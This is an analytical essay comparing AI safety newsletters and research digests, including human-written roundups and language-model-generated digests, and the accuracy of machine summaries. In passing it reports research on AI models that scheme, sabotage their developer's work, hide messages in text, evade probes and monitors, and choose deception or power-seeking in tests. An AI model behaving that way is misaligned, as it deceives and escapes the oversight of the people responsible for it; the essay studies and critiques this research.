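A post can also go out of date quickly. In #192, Mowshowitz told readers that Google's announcement of a new model had largely invalidated his separate post on the previous model, which Google had released two weeks earlier.

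### Objections to long roundups

An obvious complaint about the series is that few people have time to read it. Mowshowitz marks his favourite sections in bold and those he considers "highly skippable" in italics, and readers can use the contents list to go straight to a subject. The marking helps less than it might, because in #193 he put only two headings in bold and one in italics, leaving readers to sort through the other 27 sections themselves. He evidently knows that readers are short of time, since he was due to give a conference talk in November 2026 on how to keep up with AI when time is limited.

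A second objection is that he relies too heavily on social media. In the first two sections of #193, nine of the ten links go to posts on X. Some of those posts are good sources, such as Elon Musk's explanation that his company's Grok Bot cost far too much to run for the revenue it earned. Others are passing remarks by people Mowshowitz follows, and he might never see a careful paper by a researcher who doesn't promote it on X.

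He gave a defence in the August interview, when discussing whether companies might publish misleading safety tests. He argued that if a company reports that its new model is honest and the model keeps lying to people, users will say so on social media within a couple of days. A digest that quotes them therefore includes a check on the company's claims. This works well for faults that users can see, but it would help little with a model that behaves well in ordinary use and badly when nobody is watching.

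In the same interview, Mowshowitz discussed Labenz's practice of feeding a language model the posts he liked on X to keep it informed about current events. Mowshowitz thought this might be a brilliant idea, but warned that a model that has read exactly what its user has read can no longer offer an independent opinion. A similar concern applies to people who follow AI mainly through Mowshowitz.

The series also depends on one person's judgement. Mowshowitz's long quotations help somewhat, because readers can judge from an opponent's own words whether he has been fair. Comments also help a little. One LessWrong commenter on *AI #123* examined a paper from that issue on whether language models can come up with good research ideas. Others had been impressed that the model's ideas were almost as good as people's, but the commenter asked how good the people's ideas had been in absolute terms, and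 noted that nobody had developed them over days or weeks of research, as scientists normally would.

Another reader commented on Mowshowitz's *AI #49*, which discussed a paper on forecasting time series with transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The reader said that somebody had published a reply to the paper a year later, but had not read either paper. The same reader mocked a medical study for calling its approach to treating strokes groundbreaking when the approach consisted of asking GPT-4 what to do.

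Such comments show that some people read the entries closely enough to correct them, but they are much weaker evidence of how many people use the series, or for what. Under the LessWrong copy of *AI #1*, by Mowshowitz, a reader who had read the whole post thanked him for being so comprehensive. The copy of #193 on his own site drew 53 comments, while issues of the Center's newsletter that autumn drew between two and eight. LessWrong's karma, the points users award by voting, is even weaker evidence, because a vote may mean that someone learned from an issue, agreed with it or was just glad that it came out again.

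Old entries are hard to find. An issue's title usually refers to one or two of its stories, so nobody could guess from "Let's Make a Deal", the title of #38, that the issue mentions a paper on deceptive alignment. To direct readers to one of Mowshowitz's discussions, Scott Alexander once had to tell them to search the page for "The Quest for Sane Regulations". Separate posts, such as "The Most Forbidden Technique", avoid this problem because each has its own title and an address people can easily link to. Entries that appear only in a weekly issue have no equivalent of Shah's spreadsheet, where readers could look up a paper by name.

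### Monday AI Radar

Monday AI Radar is a much shorter weekly roundup that also appears on LessWrong. Judging by its numbering, it began in late 2025. Issue #19, from about the end of March 2026, has 22 items, most only a few sentences long, under 11 headings. It begins with a "top pick", so a reader with five minutes would know where to start. The pick is four graphs by the researcher Boaz Barak on the state of AI safety, and the writer largely agrees with all four of Barak's points.

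The writer gives opinions as openly as Mowshowitz does, but in far less space. In one item, the writer recommends an essay by Dean Ball, who doubts that even a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity, since intelligence alone does not make it all-powerful. The writer accepts that premise but rejects the conclusion, because such a system would not need to succeed instantly and would find a way in time. The writer also recommends a reply by another author. The item summarizes the disagreement fairly, but offers little to change the mind of someone who already sided with Ball.

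The Radar has even less on technical safety research than the sections of #193 do. The heading "Alignment and interpretability" has one item, on OpenAI's account of how it writes the rules for its models' behaviour. Near the end, the writer links to Fabien Roger's list of his favourite AI safety papers of 2025 without describing any of them, and says the challenge is finding time to read them. The writer also recommends a three-and-a-half-hour interview with Mowshowitz as a good overview of his worldview, but warns that it is "brutally long".

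## Paper digests and yearly reviews by researchers, 2023 to 2026

The monthly digest AI Safety at the Frontier covers research but not news. Johannes Gasteiger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, picks a handful of new papers about the most capable models, explains them and points out their weaknesses. He describes the digest on Substack as "Best of AI safety research on frontier models. Obviously, subjective."

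Reletter's *AI Safety at the Frontier* page listed 29 issues in June 2026, the latest covering January. At one issue a month, the first would have covered September 2023. In November 2026, Substack listed the digest's launch as "2 years ago", which suggests a slightly later start, so Gasteiger may have covered some of the early months retrospectively.

At least two more issues of *AI Safety at the Frontier* came out after January 2026, before a joint issue for May and June that opened with Anthropic research on the concepts a model uses when it reasons silently. *Paper Highlights of October 2026* (Gasteiger, 2026), published on 3 November, covered eight subjects, including OpenAI's monitoring and incidents, simulated tests of control methods and the ways models inherit misalignment. Gasteiger has been more punctual than most of the people who started digests in 2022. He announced each issue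 from April to October 2025 on his social media page between one and 17 days after the month ended (Gasteiger, 2025).

At first Gasteiger covered only papers. In the August 2024 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2024), he said he left out LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts because he wanted to help people who mainly followed those forums and might miss research published elsewhere. Pope had written his roundups for much the same readers. By January 2025, in *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), Gasteiger had relaxed the rule to "primarily concerned with papers". That April he included an essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who argued that developers should surround early advanced systems with many independent safeguards and correct problems as they find them.

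Each issue begins with one-sentence summaries of the "paper of the month" and each of the other highlights. A typical entry has three paragraphs, in which Gasteiger explains why the problem matters, then what the researchers did and found, and finally how the result relates to other work and what might be wrong with it. After each title he gives the researchers' institutions instead of their names.

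### What models learn from stories about AI

In January 2026, Gasteiger covered a paper on "alignment pretraining". During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Developers do most of their alignment work later, during post-training, when they teach the model to behave like a helpful assistant. But the pretraining text includes science fiction, news and safety research in which AI systems lie to people and seize power. Gasteiger explains the worry that models learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave, and that warnings about misaligned AI therefore help to produce it.

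Researchers from Geodesic Research, Oxford and Cambridge tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the content about AI. In two of the four versions, artificial documents about AI systems that behaved well or badly made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then gave the models multiple-choice questions about situations in which an AI could deceive people, seek power, protect its goals from change or deliberately underperform.

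| Pretraining text about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% |
| Filtered out | 31% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Filtering removed a little under a third of the misaligned choices. A model trained on almost no text about AI still made misaligned choices in 31% of cases, so stories about AI cannot be the only cause. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices far more than removing bad ones did. Adding more bad examples raised the rate by only six percentage points, perhaps because ordinary text already contains plenty of them.

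Gasteiger also reports that the model improved on questions for which the researchers had written no documents, which suggests that it had not only learned the answers from the added documents. The difference persisted after both models went through the same post-training. The model with good examples then made misaligned choices in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on unfiltered text and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. Developers could get most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of training, and the models scored two to four percentage points lower on tests of general ability.

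He then lists the limits of the study. The researchers asked models what they would choose but did not watch them act. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and their post-training did not target the behaviours in the test. The researchers trained each version only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary by chance. Gasteiger adds that nobody has explained why, after post-training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text.

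He nevertheless calls the main finding "well-supported and practically relevant". That is generous after such a list, though chance is unlikely to explain a drop from 45% to 9%. The odd result is a bigger problem for the theory than he suggests, because a model that becomes what it reads about should have stayed worst after reading the worst examples. The multiple-choice format is also a limitation, because a model that has read many stories about well-behaved AI may recognise the approved answer and still act differently on a real task. Gasteiger mentions this limitation in the entry, but the one-line summary at the top of the issue refers to a reduction in "misaligned behavior".

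In Shah's terms, the entry is an explanation rather than an advertisement, but Gasteiger does not separate out his opinions as Shah did. He sometimes notes that the researchers acknowledged a limitation themselves. He does not do so in this entry, so readers cannot tell which criticisms are his.

### Two laboratories, one defence

The January 2026 issue has two papers of the month, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had independently published work on the same defence against misuse. Both groups use a probe to screen every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones to a language model. Having a second language model check every conversation might double the cost of running the service. A probe is much cheaper because it reads internal activity that the model already produces.

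Gasteiger describes each system before comparing them. Anthropic's system passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage and uses a fortieth of the computation that its previous kind of checker needed. It refuses 0.05% of requests in normal use, down from 0.38%. Google DeepMind concentrated on long texts, where a small amount of harmful material is easy to miss. A standard probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long texts, while the best new design missed 3%, even though the researchers had trained it only on short texts. When they passed 8% of cases to a language model, the combined system made fewer errors than the language model alone.

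The comparison includes information missing from both abstracts. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the network and judges a request together with its answer, while Google DeepMind's reads one layer and judges only the request. Anthropic tested its system on questions about weapons, and Google DeepMind tested its own on cyberattacks, which Gasteiger considers harder to police. Google DeepMind found that known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time. Because the tests differed, the companies' error rates can't be used to rank the two systems. But two groups arrived at nearly the same design separately, which gives readers more reason to trust the basic approach than one paper would.

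Gasteiger also notes that both papers deal with misuse by people, so neither group tested whether a model could learn to evade a probe during training. This is the danger behind Mowshowitz's "most forbidden technique". A company could therefore be wrong to rely on a probe to catch a malicious model, even if the probe is excellent at catching malicious customers.

He had made similar connections before. *Paper Highlights November 24* (2024) opens with a framework for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Researchers at Apollo Research, the UK's AI Safety Institute and several other organisations had worked out how a developer might argue that a model will not cause a disaster by scheming (behaving well while secretly pursuing its own goals). The developer could argue that the model cannot scheme, that it could not do catastrophic harm even if it schemed,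 or that the developer's controls would catch it in time.

Gasteiger then uses the framework to introduce the papers that follow. To argue that a model could not do great harm, a developer needs to know how well it can do AI research, so he covers a benchmark from METR. With two hours for each task, AI agents scored four times as high as human experts, but the experts did better when both had eight hours. He warns that the benchmark might exaggerate how much real research AI could automate, because the tasks were short and had clear goals. For the argument from control, he describes a study in which a weaker, trusted model monitors a stronger one and gives it less freedom when its past actions look suspicious. A reader new to safety cases would learn from this sequence what such experiments are for.

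### Judgements that can be checked later

Another entry in the November 2024 issue covers the "two-hop curse". Researchers separately taught models whom a fictional person had married and where the spouse was born. The models could recall each fact, but when asked where the person's spouse was born, they did no better than chance unless they wrote out the steps. Gasteiger called the experiments "clean and convincing" but wrote that it was unclear how general the limitation was. He reasoned that if models could not combine facts silently, they would have to reveal more of their thinking, which would make them easier to supervise.

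His caution was justified, because the lead research in the joint issue of May and June 2026 found that models have a small internal workspace of concepts that carries reasoning over several steps. This weakens the hope that models must write down their reasoning in order to do it, though it does not contradict the older experiment in the earlier issue, which found that models could combine facts that had appeared together in training.

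Gasteiger sometimes criticizes papers' methods sternly. In April 2025 he covered an MIT paper on whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. The researchers treated supervision as a set of games and gave the players Elo ratings, the measure of playing strength used in chess. They modeled how skill at each game rises with general ability, then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher. A chess player with that advantage would be expected to score about 10 points in 11 games. The estimated success rates ranged from 9.8% in a war game to 51.4% in a debate.

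Gasteiger objected that the curve was "ad-hoc" and fitted many of the games badly. For the stronger side in the debates, its R² was as low as 0.0136, so it accounted for little more than 1% of the variation. He also thought the researchers had probably underestimated how deceptive models could be, because they only prompted the models to deceive, rather than training them to. He still found the results "quite discouraging". He did not point out that the most encouraging estimate, that supervision would work half the time in debate, came from the game with the worst fit he mentions, which makes it weak evidence of either success or failure.

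In August 2024 Gasteiger wrote about a method, which the Center for AI Safety had helped develop, for protecting downloadable models from people who want to remove their safeguards. He said it improved substantially on earlier attempts but broke quickly when an attacker used a different kind of fine-tuning, and that nobody knew how much it interfered with harmless uses.

Few readers replied publicly to Gasteiger's digest. The LessWrong copy of the August 2024 issue had no comments, while an essay by Bowman posted about an hour earlier had 49. Gasteiger therefore didn't receive the kind of corrections that Pope had received from his readers.

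### Five papers out of seven

Gasteiger gives researchers' institutions, so readers can easily count how often he picks papers from his own employer. The table covers four issues and leaves out papers that he mentions only in passing, without an institution.

| Issue | Papers | Listing Anthropic | Source of the paper of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 9 | 0 | Google DeepMind |
| November 2024 | 9 | 2 | Apollo Research and others |
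| April 2025 | 10 | 2 | Redwood Research and MATS |
| January 2026 | 7 | 5 | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |

Five of the seven papers list Anthropic, which is a high share. The simplest innocent explanation is that the company publishes a lot of this research. It also works with many outsiders, and three of the five papers also list other institutions or independent researchers. Two of those three list MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors.

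Gasteiger's subject also makes him more likely to pick papers from large companies. In 2024 he described his selection as mainly research based on machine learning, and by January 2025 he had added "frontier models" to the description. Only a company that has such models can test a new defence on its real traffic or rehearse its pre-release audits. Academics can study models that anyone can download, but those are usually less capable.

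His job does not seem enough to explain this. He announced his own Anthropic research in March 2025, but only two of the ten papers in the April issue came from the company. He also did not always choose work that flattered Anthropic. One of the five papers from January 2026 found that people could use the harmless answers of well-guarded models, including Anthropic's, to make an unguarded model more dangerous. Gasteiger concluded that safeguards on a model's output have "fundamental limits" against this.

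Gasteiger also described the limits of a more reassuring Anthropic paper. Researchers there had trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two normal ones. An auditor with an automated assistant identified all five correctly within two hours, but the assistant alone flagged only the most blatant saboteur. He concluded that people still need to read transcripts themselves. He also noted that the saboteurs had made no attempt to hide, so a careful schemer would be harder to catch.

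Four issues are too few to establish bias. A better test would compare Anthropic's share of his selections with its share of all the papers he could have chosen. Even if his selection is fair, he is often judging his colleagues' work, which readers could allow for if they knew where he works. His social media profile says that he works at Anthropic and that his opinions are his own, but Reletter's short biography calls him only a "Research scientist working on AI safety & alignment", and he does not mention his employer in the January entries.

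### Longer lists and a narrower subject

Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, runs a digest called *AI Safety Papers*. Its headlines mostly list each issue's contents. A July 2025 issue led with papers on monitoring models for scheming, attacks on a network's internal representations, and early signs that models can hide messages in ordinary text. The subtitle listed several more, including one on making large models more efficient, which is not mainly a safety problem. According to Reletter's *AI Safety Papers* page, a 2026 issue led with research on how well models follow written constitutions and on keeping a model safe while developers fine-tune it.

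A researcher can tell from such a headline whether an issue is worth opening, without waiting for a monthly choice of the best paper. The headlines are less useful to readers who don't already know the terms. Readers also can't tell from them which paper matters most, whereas Gasteiger always names the most important one and gives it the most space.

The two digests overlap, which provides a small check on their selections. In the summer of 2025, both Gasteiger and Dotiwalla picked papers on hidden messages and on persona vectors, which are patterns of activity in a network that correspond to character traits such as flattery. The persona vectors paper came from researchers in an Anthropic programme, and someone at a rival company also recommended it. A reader who followed both digests could notice when only one of them picked a company's paper, but both selections would still come from people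 inside large AI companies.

Jonas Freund's AI Risk Management Newsletter is for readers interested specifically in risk management, such as people responsible for deciding whether a company's precautions are adequate. They may have little use for a new way to read a network's internal activity. Gasteiger covers risk management when a paper on it bears on frontier models, as the one on safety cases did, but he includes only a few papers in each issue, and most of them report experiments.

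### The yearly overview

In 2019 a reader of the Alignment Newsletter asked Shah for a yearly overview. Readers could learn from a weekly issue what had come out, but not which lines of research were growing or how they fitted together. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* comes closest to such an overview. Arb Research, a small research consultancy, published the third yearly edition at the end of 2025, after editions in 2023 and 2024.

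For that edition, the reviewers went through every alignment paper on the main preprint site, all of the year's Alignment Forum posts and a year's worth of Twitter. They call the review shallow because they are not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. They produced a structured list of about 800 links, with a spreadsheet of research agendas and papers. An agenda here is a line of work that several people pursue for the same reason, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

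An entry on a research agenda describes the work in a sentence or two and gives its "theory of change", meaning how the work is supposed to make AI safer. Many entries also name researchers and funders, link to critiques and list the long-standing alignment problems the work addresses.

The theory of change can be a form of criticism. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model according to its output, as most large companies do. They then list about a dozen assumptions behind it, including that models will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that alignment is easier than the capabilities that would make a model dangerous. The reviewers do not say how likely each assumption is, but the list shows how many assumptions the approach depends on, which is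 hard to learn from papers that each improve the method a little.

Yearly reviewers can also report what did not happen. In the section on OpenAI, the reviewers write that the company has no public alignment agenda and that no named team has replaced Superalignment, its former group for controlling systems smarter than people. Neither absence would have been news in any single week. The reviewers also keep track of approaches that failed, whereas a weekly writer tends to drop a subject once people stop publishing on it.

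The review differs most clearly from a monthly digest where both cover the same subject, such as alignment pretraining. The review describes the idea behind it as a loop in which people write stories about how AI systems behave, the stories become training data, and the data shapes how later systems behave. According to its theory of change, researchers should measure how strong this effect is, write better stories and then control which ones a model learns from. In January 2026, a few weeks after the review came out, Gasteiger covered an experiment on the first two steps, including its percentages and its faults. The review explains why someone might run such an experiment, while his entry reports what happened without mentioning that other people were already working in this area.

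A monthly digest can tell researchers about a result before they start a similar experiment, which they may have finished by the time the next yearly review appears. A monthly writer also has space to explain why an experiment is weak. The Arb reviewers had two hours for each agenda, which might include many papers, so they mostly had to rely on links to other people's critiques. But Gasteiger covers only seven to ten papers a month, or roughly a hundred a year, and he chooses them for their interest, so his digests don't cover the whole field.

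The reviewers left out policy, misuse, security and most work on restraining AI capabilities, and they admit that they mostly capture research that could already be written up as a paper. A search of this kind can easily miss early or hard-to-explain ideas. They invited corrections in the comments and promised to edit the review, so the LessWrong version can improve after publication, unlike an emailed digest.

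Their funding also creates a possible conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the review and is listed in it as a funder of some of the research. The conflict is less serious because the reviewers don't rank the agendas, but their descriptions may still influence which projects newcomers join. They published their data and the software that processed it, so outsiders can check what they included. Someone could also use the spreadsheet to help test whether Gasteiger favoured his employer in 2025, by comparing his choices with the year's papers.

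Gavin Leech, one of Arb's founders, wrote an editorial for the 2025 edition giving his overall view of the year, but it outgrew the review and he published it separately as "AI in 2025: gestalt". Readers could use the lists without accepting his view, but unlike Shah's opinions, the editorial did not appear next to the work it discussed.

Gasteiger appraised individual papers every month and often connected them, while the Arb reviewers connected whole research agendas once a year but did less to assess the evidence for each. A reader who wanted the critical synthesis that Shah had once tried to provide in a single weekly email now had to combine the two. The Arb reviewers conceded that their review was "still too long to read", even with some subjects left out.

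## Digests selected or written by language models, 2026

The Guardrail, a website with a weekly email digest, runs several hundred papers through a language model each week and recommends ten. By comparison, Gasteiger picks roughly a hundred papers a year for *AI Safety at the Frontier*. The Guardrail sent a test email on 8 January 2026 and its first full issue on 12 January.

The site's builder described the process in an EA Forum post, *The Guardrail*. A program collects new papers every day from arXiv, the main preprint site. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, checks whether each paper is relevant to AI safety, sorts it by subject using ten broad areas and 52 narrower tags, and summarizes its abstract in one or two sentences. Once a week, the site ranks the papers by significance and novelty and selects ten for an "Editor's Choice". The email gives each of the top five a sentence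 on why it matters, a short summary and scores out of ten, and gives the other five one sentence each.

The builder has published the site's code, and a grant from BlueDot Impact paid for the work. The emails do not name an editor. Neither the emails nor the forum post mentions anyone reading the papers or checking the text before an issue goes out. The post also does not specify which model does the weekly ranking.

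Nobody seems to have proofread the first issue of The Guardrail's *Weekly Digest* (2026), in which four of the five main summaries break off in mid-sentence. One describes COMPASS, a test of whether models obey an organisation's own rules. It reports that models respect lists of what is allowed but fail to enforce prohibitions, and ends at "refusing only 13". The two issues covering 4 to 17 May have no broken sentences, so somebody had apparently fixed the fault by then.

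### Ten papers, whatever the volume

| Period in 2026 | Papers screened per week | Share in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January to 1 February | 707 (average) | 1.4% |
| 2 February to 1 March | 947 (average) | 1.1% |
| 2 to 29 March | 950 (average) | 1.1% |
| 4 to 10 May | 839 | 1.2% |
| 11 to 17 May | 2,591 | 0.4% |

The number of papers rose by about a third between January and February and then levelled off. In mid-May it briefly jumped to three times the previous week's number. Researchers may have been posting papers they had just submitted to NeurIPS, which usually has its deadline in May. The previous issue had come out two days late, so a problem in collecting the papers could also explain the jump.

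Even an ordinary week has too many papers for one person to screen. Shah said he needed about five minutes to decide whether an item belonged in his newsletter. At that speed, screening would take 79 hours for an average week in March 2026 and 216 for the week in mid-May, not counting time to write. Shah never tried to look at everything, but finding papers through blogs and social media favours researchers who are well known or good at promoting themselves. A program that collects every new paper gives other researchers a chance. In the week of 4 May, the paper at the top of the list had a single author.

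The digest always chooses ten papers, so its acceptance rate depends only on how many came out that week and doesn't measure how strict the selection is. The rate was about one in 70 in the first issue and one in 259 (0.4%) in mid-May, though nothing suggests that the May papers were worse. It is also unclear from the issues whether the totals include papers that the model rejected as irrelevant to safety.

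The scores do little to explain the choices. In the first issue and the two from May, all 15 top-five papers scored 9.0 overall and 9 for novelty. High marks are natural at the top of a list, but in two of the three issues the papers ranked second to fifth also have identical marks for significance and quality. Readers can't tell why one paper ranked above another or how narrowly others missed the list.

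Language models may also rate research too highly. *Generics in science communication* found that models rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople or experts did. This is a reason not to treat this digest's scores as a substitute for a researcher's opinion, though it does not prove that the scores are inflated.

The builder acknowledges that the relevance filter admits some irrelevant papers and rejects some relevant ones. The first issue gave an honourable mention to EternalMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, describing mathematics as "a domain critical for safety". Readers can recognise this as a stretch and skip the paper, but they can't tell when the filter has rejected a good safety paper. The site also takes papers only from arXiv and the 2025 editions of two conferences, so it misses research that appears only on a forum or a company's website.

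### The second-ranked paper of 2,591

The Guardrail's *Weekly Digest* of 18 May 2026 gave second place to a paper by Zabir Al Nazi and Shubhashis Roy Dipta on "prospective metacognitive control", which means judging in advance which tasks to attempt, in what order and with how much effort. According to the entry, their TRIAGE framework measures how well language models do this when resources are limited, and reveals "significant deficiencies".

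The entry makes a very clear selection, putting one paper ahead of 2,589 others, but explains little about that paper. It leaves out which models the researchers tested, what the tasks were and how badly the models did. In Shah's terms it is an advertisement, shorter than the one Hendrycks wrote for TruthfulQA.

The appraisal consists of three unexplained scores: 9 for significance, 9 for novelty and 8 for quality. The words "novel" and "crucial" add little, because authors commonly use them to describe their own work. The entry mentions no limitations and suggests no further tests.

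The entry on TRIAGE doesn't connect the paper to earlier work either, although five days before, The Guardrail had led with an obviously relevant paper, "The Compliance Trap", on how instructions that force a model to comply can damage its metacognition. A researcher would want to know whether the two papers measured the same ability. The entry's only comment is that autonomous agents must manage resources reliably to avoid failure.

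The digest missed a more important connection between its January and May issues. In January it featured Project Ariadne, which changes individual steps in an agent's written reasoning to test whether the reasoning produces the answer. The introduction described the project as "proving" that such reasoning is often an after-the-fact rationalisation. One of the honourable mentions of 18 May is a paper that found a flaw in studies that corrupt a model's chain of thought, and the flaw undermines a key method for testing whether the reasoning is faithful. The May issue does not discuss whether the flaw affects Ariadne.

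The digest does better as a record, because its emails are in a public archive and the site's tags let readers look up papers by subject, much as Shah's spreadsheet did. The site could also use the tags to link new entries to earlier ones, as Shah did.

### A feed that includes other digests

Alignment Research Feed is billed as a personalised feed of AI safety research. It includes papers, essays, podcasts and other newsletters, each with a one- or two-sentence summary. Of 20 entries dated from about mid-February to 20 April 2026, at least eight are issues of other newsletters, six of them Jack Clark's Import AI. The front page does not show who made the feed or how the summaries are produced, though their uniform style suggests that a language model writes them.

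Summarising a digest removes most of what made it useful. The feed's summary of issue #19 of the ML Safety Newsletter mentions that training on confessions "aims to improve detection of LLM misbehavior", but leaves out Blair's warning about how the method could backfire. The summary would help someone decide whether to open the issue, but is no substitute for reading it.

Some entries do preserve caveats. One describes David Johnston's method for predicting when models will start to exploit flaws in their training, and reports that its estimates are unreliable early in training and that it still needs testing in real training runs. But an entry on how emotion concepts influence a model's output states without qualification that the models "do not have subjective experiences". An experiment on a model's internal concepts can't settle that, and the entry doesn't make clear whether the claim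 was a finding or an assumption.

### How accurate machine summaries are

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether language models make scientific findings sound broader than they are. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. A summary's conclusion counted as broader if it dropped a quantity or a limit on who was studied, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One abstract reported that two doses of a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, and a model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

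Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The researchers also compared models' summaries of new medical studies with those that experts wrote of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies almost doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary. But Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, so even then the fault was not common to all language models.

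Matt Grawitch objected in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They judged only whether the conclusions went beyond the original, not whether the broader conclusions were justified.

Their figures also apply poorly to machine learning. The highest rates come from medical abstracts, which are cautiously written. Only 20 of those 100 abstracts already had a broad conclusion, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo added 30 broad conclusions to the medical set and only three to the general science set. Machine learning researchers also tend to generalize, writing in the present tense about "language models" as a whole. A digest can therefore repeat a paper's exaggerated claim without exaggerating it further.

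Tests of factual accuracy have given better results. For *SciZoom* (2026), two specialists checked 223 statements a language model had written about the contributions of 50 machine learning papers. The papers fully supported 91.7% of the statements and partly supported the rest.

The closest thing to a tested automated digest comes from medicine. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, evaluated their own newsletter, which uses a language model to summarise abstracts of clinical trials. The model reported the number of participants correctly in 44.8% of cases when asked only for a summary, and in 85.4% when the prompt listed the details to include. In the earlier study, by contrast, a general request for accuracy had backfired.

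In 30 summaries from autumn 2025, Zorcic and colleagues found no more than two errors in any category. But they did not count missing details as errors or check whether the conclusions were too broad. A clinician also read every summary before it went out, a safeguard that *The Guardrail* does not mention having.

Two other studies give more reason for caution. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short summaries, which are most like those in the automated digests. The summaries varied greatly in length, and some were harder to read than the abstract. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 could often tell strong studies from weak ones but frequently overstated the evidence. For example, the model said that an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, even though it acknowledged that there were no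 randomised trials.

None of this overturns the 2025 result or confirms it for current models. Companies have long since replaced the models in that study, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to Gemini 3 Flash. Spitale and Germani (2026) still took their main figures from that study when they discussed the risk in October in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*.

### When a short summary is enough

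Spitale and Germani give a good argument for automation even though they are critics of it. People usually compare a machine's summary with what an expert would have written, but most papers never get an expert summary, so the real alternative is often to read nothing. The two also explain why a summary can be good for one purpose and bad for another. They define the value of a summary of length *L* as

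*V*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) × *U*(*L*) / *C*(*L*)

where *R* is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, *U* is how far the reader can act on the summary, and *C* is the attention it takes to read. Shortening a long summary saves attention and loses little, so its value rises. Below some length, the summary no longer includes the conditions under which the finding holds. *U* then collapses, and the value goes with it.

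How much detail a summary needs depends on how the reader will use it. Two sentences on the subject and main result may be enough for someone deciding whether to open a paper, but someone who copies them into a literature review also needs the conditions under which the result holds. Spitale and Germani expect summaries written for the first purpose to end up being used for the second, but they note that nobody has yet tracked a case of this.

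A longer summary would not solve the problem that led Shah to add opinions, because a model that reads only the abstract has little to go on except the authors' view of their work. The top paper in the issue of 18 May describes an attack on image generators that tampers with their source of random numbers, and proposes a quantum random number generator as the defence. The entry calls the weakness "critical" and the defence "robust", but does not discuss what else an attacker with that much access could do, or whether a cheaper check on the software would work.

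Tests of accuracy may even reward this dependence on the source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that people often add outside information to a summary on purpose, to give context, while language models more often make it up. An evaluation that treats both as errors would penalize human-written context such as Shah's explanation of what the Chinchilla paper meant for AI forecasts.

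Software can bring in outside sources, however. *Alignment, Control, and Agent Security* (2026), a digest issue from August, does not state who or what wrote it, but its notes refer to automated downloads and text extraction. Its longer entries run to about 400 words and list their sources, noting what each was used to check. According to one note, a website had blocked access to a preprint, so the entry relied on the preprint's title and on an essay in which the same author cites it. Spitale and Germani want summaries to be traceable in this way, though they warn that links alone prove little. They cite an evaluation of 14 models that search and write reports, in which more than 94% of the links worked but the linked source supported the sentence only 39% to 77% of the time.

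*Alignment, Control, and Agent Security* also connects new results to older ones. It follows Truthful AI's experiments on weird generalisation, which Blair had covered in January, with a later paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common remedies, including the "inoculation" that Mowshowitz had put off discussing, can stop models misbehaving on standard tests, but that the misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training data. For example, models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code misbehaved again when asked to format their answers as Python strings.

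The issue has much less criticism of its own. An entry on a benchmark for legal advice lists four limitations, all of which the researchers had identified themselves. Another covers Séb Krier's proposal to divide work among many AI agents with restricted communication, so that several would have to collude to cheat. The entry's one main objection is that designers might set up the rules badly, which Krier had already conceded.

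## One paper and one policy event in each digest

The digests described so far mostly covered different material, so a strong entry in one may only mean that its subject was easier. Two items allow a closer comparison. One is a December 2025 paper on reading a language model's internal activity, which other researchers later tested in detail. The other is the AI safety accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

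### How an activation oracle works

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These hold much of what the model has worked out so far, but people can't read them directly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain questions about activations.

An activation oracle begins as a copy of the model that researchers want to examine. They run the original on a prompt and save its activations from one layer of the network. Then they write a second prompt, for the oracle, with the layer number, a row of question marks and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Each question mark holds the place of one saved activation. At that place, the researchers' software takes the oracle's own activation **h** and adds the saved one, **v**:

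**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. Dividing **v** by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖**h**‖ gives the added part the same length as **h**. If **h** has length 10 and **v** has length 200, the software shrinks **v** to length 10 before adding it. Researchers can so feed in activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjusting the scale each time.

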